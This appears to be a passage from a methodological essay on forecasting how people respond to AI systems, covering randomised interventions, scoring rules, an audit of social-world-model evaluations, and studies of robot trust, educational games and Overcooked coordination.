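A forecaster can avoid some of this ambiguity by stating what people will do. The developer in the first example could have forecast 200 false reports per 100,000 sessions if it released the agent unchanged, and 40 if it applied the fix, with the same default settings in both cases. The observed rate of 20 would then test the second forecast but not the first, which a forecaster could still exaggerate without being caught. The developer also has to write down the policy in advance, precisely enough for others to check whether people followed it. Otherwise the forecaster can excuse any miss by adding a condition afterwards.

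Medical researchers call the equivalent method *prediction under intervention*. With it, the radiotherapy model would have given two survival probabilities for patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% with treatment and 20% without, and the hospital would have seen that withholding treatment would harm them. But the hospital had previously treated everyone, so its records couldn't have supplied the 20% figure. Balcarcel and colleagues say such models ideally need data from randomised trials. Models built from ordinary records rely on the assumption that researchers have measured everything that affected both the treatment and the outcome.

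Recording how people respond to a forecast can sometimes rule out their response as the reason it was wrong. Suppose a sepsis alert flags 100 patients and predicts 40 bad outcomes, but only 20 occur. If doctors treated 95 of the patients, the treatment may explain the difference. If they treated only 5, treatment could have prevented at most 5 bad outcomes, so the alert overestimated the risk. However, the record alone can't show how well the treatment worked, because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first.

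The strongest evidence comes from randomly withholding the intervention from some people. If the developer sends 10,000 randomly chosen sessions to the unfixed agent, it should see about 20 false reports if its forecast was right, but only 2 or 3 if the true rate was 25 per 100,000. The test could cause up to about 18 extra false reports, which may be acceptable if users can easily spot and correct them, but not if the failure could destroy their data. For dangerous failures, the developer can instead replay recorded sessions through the unfixed agent with simulated tools.

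To test whether a score helps patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a *cluster-randomised trial*, which gives the score to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others. Randomising individual patients could blur the comparison, as randomising individual cases may have done in the Dane County trial with judges. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* gives the example of CONCERN, an early-warning system based on nurses' records. Preliminary results from its cluster trial suggest that it reduced deaths by 35.6%. Such a trial measures the benefit directly, whether or not the warnings still look accurate. But it can take years, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that the model may be out of date by the time the trial ends.

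If withholding a fix permanently would be unfair, an organisation can introduce it in stages and choose the order at random. Suppose failures fall from 200 to 120 per 100,000 in the first group to get the fix, and from 200 to 160 in a group still waiting. Looking only at the first group, the organisation would attribute a reduction of 80 to the fix, but half of that would probably have happened anyway. The comparison between groups ends when the last group gets the fix, so a six-week rollout can't show whether users have become less careful after a year unless a few randomly chosen groups wait that long.

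## Testing whether a model of people improves the forecast

A developer can test whether a model of people improves a forecast by making the forecast twice, with and without that model, and comparing both versions with what happens. Both versions must predict the same outcome, and the developer must finalize them before seeing the data and score them on cases that neither was fitted to. Both also need to beat a simple baseline. For example, the trained model that predicted when web users would step in was no more accurate than always predicting that they wouldn't. If the developer acts on one of the forecasts before the test ends, this may change the outcome and make the better forecast look wrong.

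### Scoring a pair of forecasts

Suppose a coding agent proposes a damaging command, and we want to forecast the chance that it runs. In the past, 60% of such commands ran, so without a model of people the forecast is always 60%. With a model of people, the forecast is 90% for this user, who has approved each of the last 50 requests within a second.

If $p$ is the forecast and $y$ is 1 if the command runs and 0 if somebody stops it, the two usual scores are

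$$\text{Brier} = (p-y)^2, \qquad \text{NLL} = -\big[y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\big].$$

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Lower is better for both.

| Forecast | Brier if it runs | Brier if stopped | NLL if it runs | NLL if stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

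One command isn't enough to show which forecast is better. Over many similar cases, the 90% forecast has the better average Brier score if more than 75% of the commands run, but the better average NLL only if more than about 77% do. Both rules are proper, so the true rate would score best under either, but they can rank two wrong forecasts differently. The NLL penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The Brier score never exceeds 1, whereas a forecast of 0.1% for something that then happens has an NLL of 6.9. So the developer also has to choose the scoring rule in advance.

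### Observed and assigned actions

Test data from recorded conversations may not show how people would respond if the system behaved differently. Let $h$ be the conversation so far, $a$ the next action and $Y$ the other person's response. Records give $P(Y \mid h, a)$, the distribution of responses when someone happened to take that action. A developer choosing what the system should do needs $P(Y \mid h, \operatorname{do}(a))$, the distribution of responses if the system were made to take that action whatever it would otherwise have done.

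Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, give the example of negotiators who make concessions when they already expect agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of buyers are keen and half are reluctant. Negotiators can hear the difference in a buyer's voice, but the transcripts don't show it.

| | Keen buyers | Reluctant buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiator makes a concession | 80% | 20% |
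| Buyer accepts, with or without a concession | 90% | 30% |

In the transcripts, buyers accept 78% of the time after a concession ($0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3$) and 42% of the time without one. But concessions have no effect here, so an AI negotiator would reach agreement 60% of the time whether it always made one or never did. A model trained on these transcripts could predict new transcripts well and still overstate the benefit of a concession by 36 percentage points.

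Records can be used to answer the second kind of question if they include everything that influenced both the action and the response, and enough examples of each action in similar situations. A language model's reply depends only on the text it receives and on chance, so complete logs of its conversations can meet the first condition. The second condition is harder, because the old model may almost never have given the reply the new one would give. Choosing the action at random solves both problems, at least for the actions in the experiment.

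### An audit of existing tests

Jiang and Wang looked for tests of this kind in 113 works on "social world models", published between 1999 and 2026. These models predict how other people or AI agents will respond. A work passed if, in the same experiment, the system or the experimenter chose the action, a real person responded, and the researchers scored a forecast of that response that used only what was known when the action was chosen.

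They could classify the main evaluation in 106 of the works:

| What the main evaluation measured | Works |
|---|---|
| Whether the model can tell what another agent currently thinks or feels | 25 |
| Whether the system succeeds at its task | 40 |
| Whether the model predicts what follows actions in recorded data | 32 |
| How a real person responds to an assigned action | 9 |

Only two of the last nine also scored a forecast that met the conditions. Five offered partial evidence, such as how well a model fitted its training data, and two measured people's responses without scoring a forecast. Jiang and Wang checked every experiment in the 25 works that used large language models and found none that met the conditions. Three involved people interacting or playing roles. In one of those, the system chose its own actions with human players, but the researchers reported game results and ratings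 instead of scoring a forecast of what the players would do.

These counts come from one sample, so they can't show how common such tests are across the field. Jiang and Wang found both positive cases only in a late search for such cases, so they may have missed others. Outside the language-model works, they considered only each work's main evaluation. They also broadened their written inclusion rule after assembling the sample, but didn't add or remove any papers when they did so. One author, who knew the hypothesis, reviewed all the classifications. The other regraded the nine assigned-action studies without seeing the first grades, agreed on seven, and identified the same two positive cases.

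The sample also leaves out relevant work. ChatBench, for example, isn't among the 25 language-model works, but its comparison of simulated users with real people comes close to meeting the three conditions for whole conversations.

### Predicting trust in a robot

Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) report one of the two positive cases in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*. They asked 32 people how much they trusted a machine to do various tasks. One experiment used a real robot that fetched household objects and moved around a room, and the other used a self-driving car in virtual reality. Each person watched the machine attempt two randomly assigned tasks, and it was programmed to either succeed at both or fail at both. The researchers then predicted how much each person would trust it with other tasks.

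They tested several models on people whose data they had held back. The table shows three of the models, with trust on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model of trust | Household: NLL | Household: average error | Driving: NLL | Driving: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 0.662 | 0.249 | 0.649 | 0.266 |
| One level for all tasks, changes with success or failure | 0.578 | 0.182 | 0.584 | 0.208 |
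| Also depends on how similar the tasks are | 0.558 | 0.158 | 0.555 | 0.172 |

This is good evidence that a model of people can improve a forecast about them. Most of the improvement came from simply letting trust rise or fall with what people had seen, and the more elaborate model added less.

However, Soh and colleagues predicted what people said about their trust in a robot after two demonstrations, while a forecaster of deployed behaviour needs to know whether people would take over from the robot. The model also contained little information about what a robot can do. It compared tasks by the words in their descriptions, and in one case it predicted that people's trust in the robot's ability to "Navigate to the moon" would be 0.83.

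### Better predictions and worse lessons

The other positive case shows that a more accurate model of people can lead to worse decisions. *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2014) studied Refraction, an online game in which children learn fractions by splitting laser beams. Many players quit early, so the researchers wanted to teach the game's concepts in an order that would keep them playing. They began by giving about 11,300 players the concepts in random order, subject to a few rules such as putting tutorials first.

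They then fitted models in which each player is in one of several hidden states. The state affects how the player behaves and whether they quit, and the next concept affects which state they move to. The researchers used each model to derive a policy for choosing the next concept.

As Mandel and colleagues increased the number of hidden states from 5 to 20, their models became better at predicting the behaviour of held-out players. But the estimated number of concepts that players would complete under the resulting policy peaked at 10 states and then fell. They argue that likelihood measures how well a model predicts everything a player does, including details that don't matter for choosing the next concept. Overfitting can't easily explain the fall, because predictions for held-out players kept improving.

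A small invented example shows how this can happen. The aim is to choose the lesson that more players will complete.

| | Complete lesson A | Complete lesson B | Lesson chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 60% | 64% | B |
| First model | 63% | 61% | A |
| Second model | 40% | 50% | B |

The first model is off by 3 percentage points for each lesson and the second by 20 and 14, but only the second leads to the right choice. A developer using a forecast to choose between two versions of a system should therefore also check whether the forecast ranks them correctly.

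The researchers estimated the decline in Refraction by importance sampling, using players whose random order happened to match what a policy would have chosen. They didn't test the policies from the larger models on new players, so they haven't confirmed that those policies teach worse. They tested a policy from a 10-state model in an experiment with 2,000 new players split among four policies. Its average score, based on concepts completed, was 32% higher than that of either a random order or the order the game's designers had chosen.

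### A proposed test with three predictors

Jiang and Wang propose adapting these two designs to a negotiation between an AI system and a person. At one point in the conversation, the system sends one of two prepared messages, chosen at random with equal probability. One makes a concession, and the other repeats the offer with a justification. Before the choice, the researchers record forecasts of whether the person will accept, from three predictors fitted to other participants:

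- The *history-only* predictor uses the conversation so far.
- The *action-only* predictor uses the average acceptance rate for each message.
- The *full* predictor uses both the conversation and the message.

The full predictor passes only if its Brier score is better than both of the others' and the 95% confidence interval for each difference excludes zero. Beating the history-only predictor shows that knowing which message the system sends improves the forecast. That could be because one message works better on average, so the full predictor also has to beat the action-only predictor. The action-only predictor resembles a model-only forecast because it assumes that people respond to a message the same way whatever came before it.

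Even a perfect model of people may win by only a small margin. Suppose half the conversations have been friendly and half tense, and people accept at these rates:

| Conversation so far | After a concession | After a repeated offer |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 80% | 60% |
| Tense | 40% | 20% |

A full predictor that knows all four rates has an expected Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.21 for the history-only predictor and 0.24 for the action-only predictor. With one message per participant, a study would need about 630 people for an 80% chance of detecting the full predictor's advantage over the history-only predictor, and about 160 for its advantage over the action-only predictor. A study of 50 people that found no benefit from modelling them would therefore be weak evidence that there is none.

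Lost replies can also bias the result, because they may differ from the recorded ones. Jiang and Wang would count someone who leaves the conversation as not accepting. For replies lost for technical reasons, they would calculate the best and worst results those replies could have produced.

The same design could work for a coding agent. The developer could randomly vary whether a permission request shows only the command or also lists the files the command would delete, and predict whether the user refuses. Like the negotiation, this would test only the next response. It wouldn't show how users behave after seeing the longer request for a month.

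### Playing Overcooked with people

Researchers have more often tested whether a model of people makes an AI system a better partner. The best-known example is *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), which used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and try to deliver as many soups as possible.

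In *self-play*, an agent learns the game by playing with copies of itself. Its score with those copies is a model-only forecast of its score with people, and this forecast was much too high. In one kitchen, self-play agents learned to use only one of the two pots. When a person filled the other pot, the agent waited for them to deliver soup from the first.

The researchers also recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, trained a model to imitate the players, and trained an agent to cooperate with that model. Then 60 people each played in all five kitchens with one of three kinds of agent. The agent trained with the human model beat the other two in three kitchens and did about as well as the better of them in the rest. Overall, it scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play (p = 0.01) or with a small population of other AI agents (p < 0.01).

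This result depends partly on which games count. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games, many of them because the participants mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Some users of a deployed system will also want to see where it fails, so a forecaster should probably include such people.

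Later work challenged the idea that the agent needed to learn from people. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent with 32 different AI partners, each at three levels of skill. In games with 114 people, this agent delivered more soups than one trained with a human model (t = 7.8), which again did better than one trained by self-play (t = 4.5). The comparison may slightly understate how much a human model can help, because this one was trained on only half of the five games recorded per kitchen.

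In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) suggest why variety helps. They trained ten agents separately, then paired them with one another. They trained another ten that started their practice games from a much wider range of situations.

| Kitchen | Self-play: with itself | Self-play: with others | Wider practice: with itself | Wider practice: with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
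| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

So much of the problem was that a new partner led the agents into situations they had never practised. Carroll and colleagues had considered a similar explanation, that their human model had helped simply by exposing the agent to more situations, but thought this unlikely. Gessler and colleagues' results make it more plausible, but they paired AI agents only with each other, so their scores don't show how much wider practice would help agents work with people.

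Artificial partners can't replace information about people if people want something the game's score doesn't capture. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who tries to make tomato soup with an agent trained by the method of Strouse and colleagues. The agent adds onions anyway, which makes the soup worthless.

### When a model of people makes the forecast worse

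A model of people removes one source of error and adds another. For any forecast of a fixed quantity, such as the share of damaging commands that run,

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

The bias is how far off the forecast is on average, and the variance is how much it would change if the forecaster collected the data again. If a forecast without a model of people has bias $b$ and no variance, adding one helps only if

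$$c^2 + v < b^2,$$

where $c$ is the bias of the new forecast and $v$ its variance.

Suppose 45% of damaging commands ran with the last release of a coding agent, and 50% will run with the next one because users have become less careful. The developer can plant harmless commands that look dangerous and count how many people approve. With $n$ planted commands and a true approval rate $q$, the variance is $q(1-q)/n$. In percentage points, the possible forecasts compare as follows:

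| Forecast | Bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody stops any command | 50 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Same share as last time | −5 | 0 | 25 |
| Test with 50 planted commands, real users | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Test with 400 planted commands, real users | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Test with 400 planted commands, paid testers who approve 58% | 8 | 6 | 70 |

All three tests are far better than assuming that nobody intervenes, but only one beats the previous share. The small test is unbiased, but its variance is too high. The test with paid testers has little variance but is too biased, and more data wouldn't fix that, because its squared error would still be 64 even with a million commands.

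Whether a model of people improves a forecast thus depends on how much error the forecast has without it. In the medical trial, tests of the AI models alone overstated people's success at naming a condition so badly that even poorly simulated patients improved the forecast. OpenAI's forecasts from replays of real conversations had less error to begin with, which may be why simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve them.

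A model of people can do even more damage if a system acts on its predictions. Carroll and colleagues also built Overcooked agents that planned ahead instead of learning by practice, and tested them with a simulated human partner. An agent with an exact model of this partner did better than one that assumed perfect play. But when the agent planned with a slightly different human model, trained on the other half of the same recorded games, the pair often got stuck in loops and scored few or no points. They got stuck partly because both always chose the action they ranked as best or most likely, so nothing broke the loop.

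A model that isn't accurate enough to use alone can still improve a forecast in combination with another. If the new forecast is unbiased, the best weight to give it is

$$w = \frac{b^2}{b^2 + v},$$

with the rest going to the old forecast. For the test with 50 planted commands, $w$ is $25/(25+50)$, or one third. The combined forecast has an expected squared error of about 17, compared with 25 for the previous share alone and 50 for the test alone. The developer can calculate $v$ from the size of the test, but has to estimate $b$ from how much the share changed between earlier releases.
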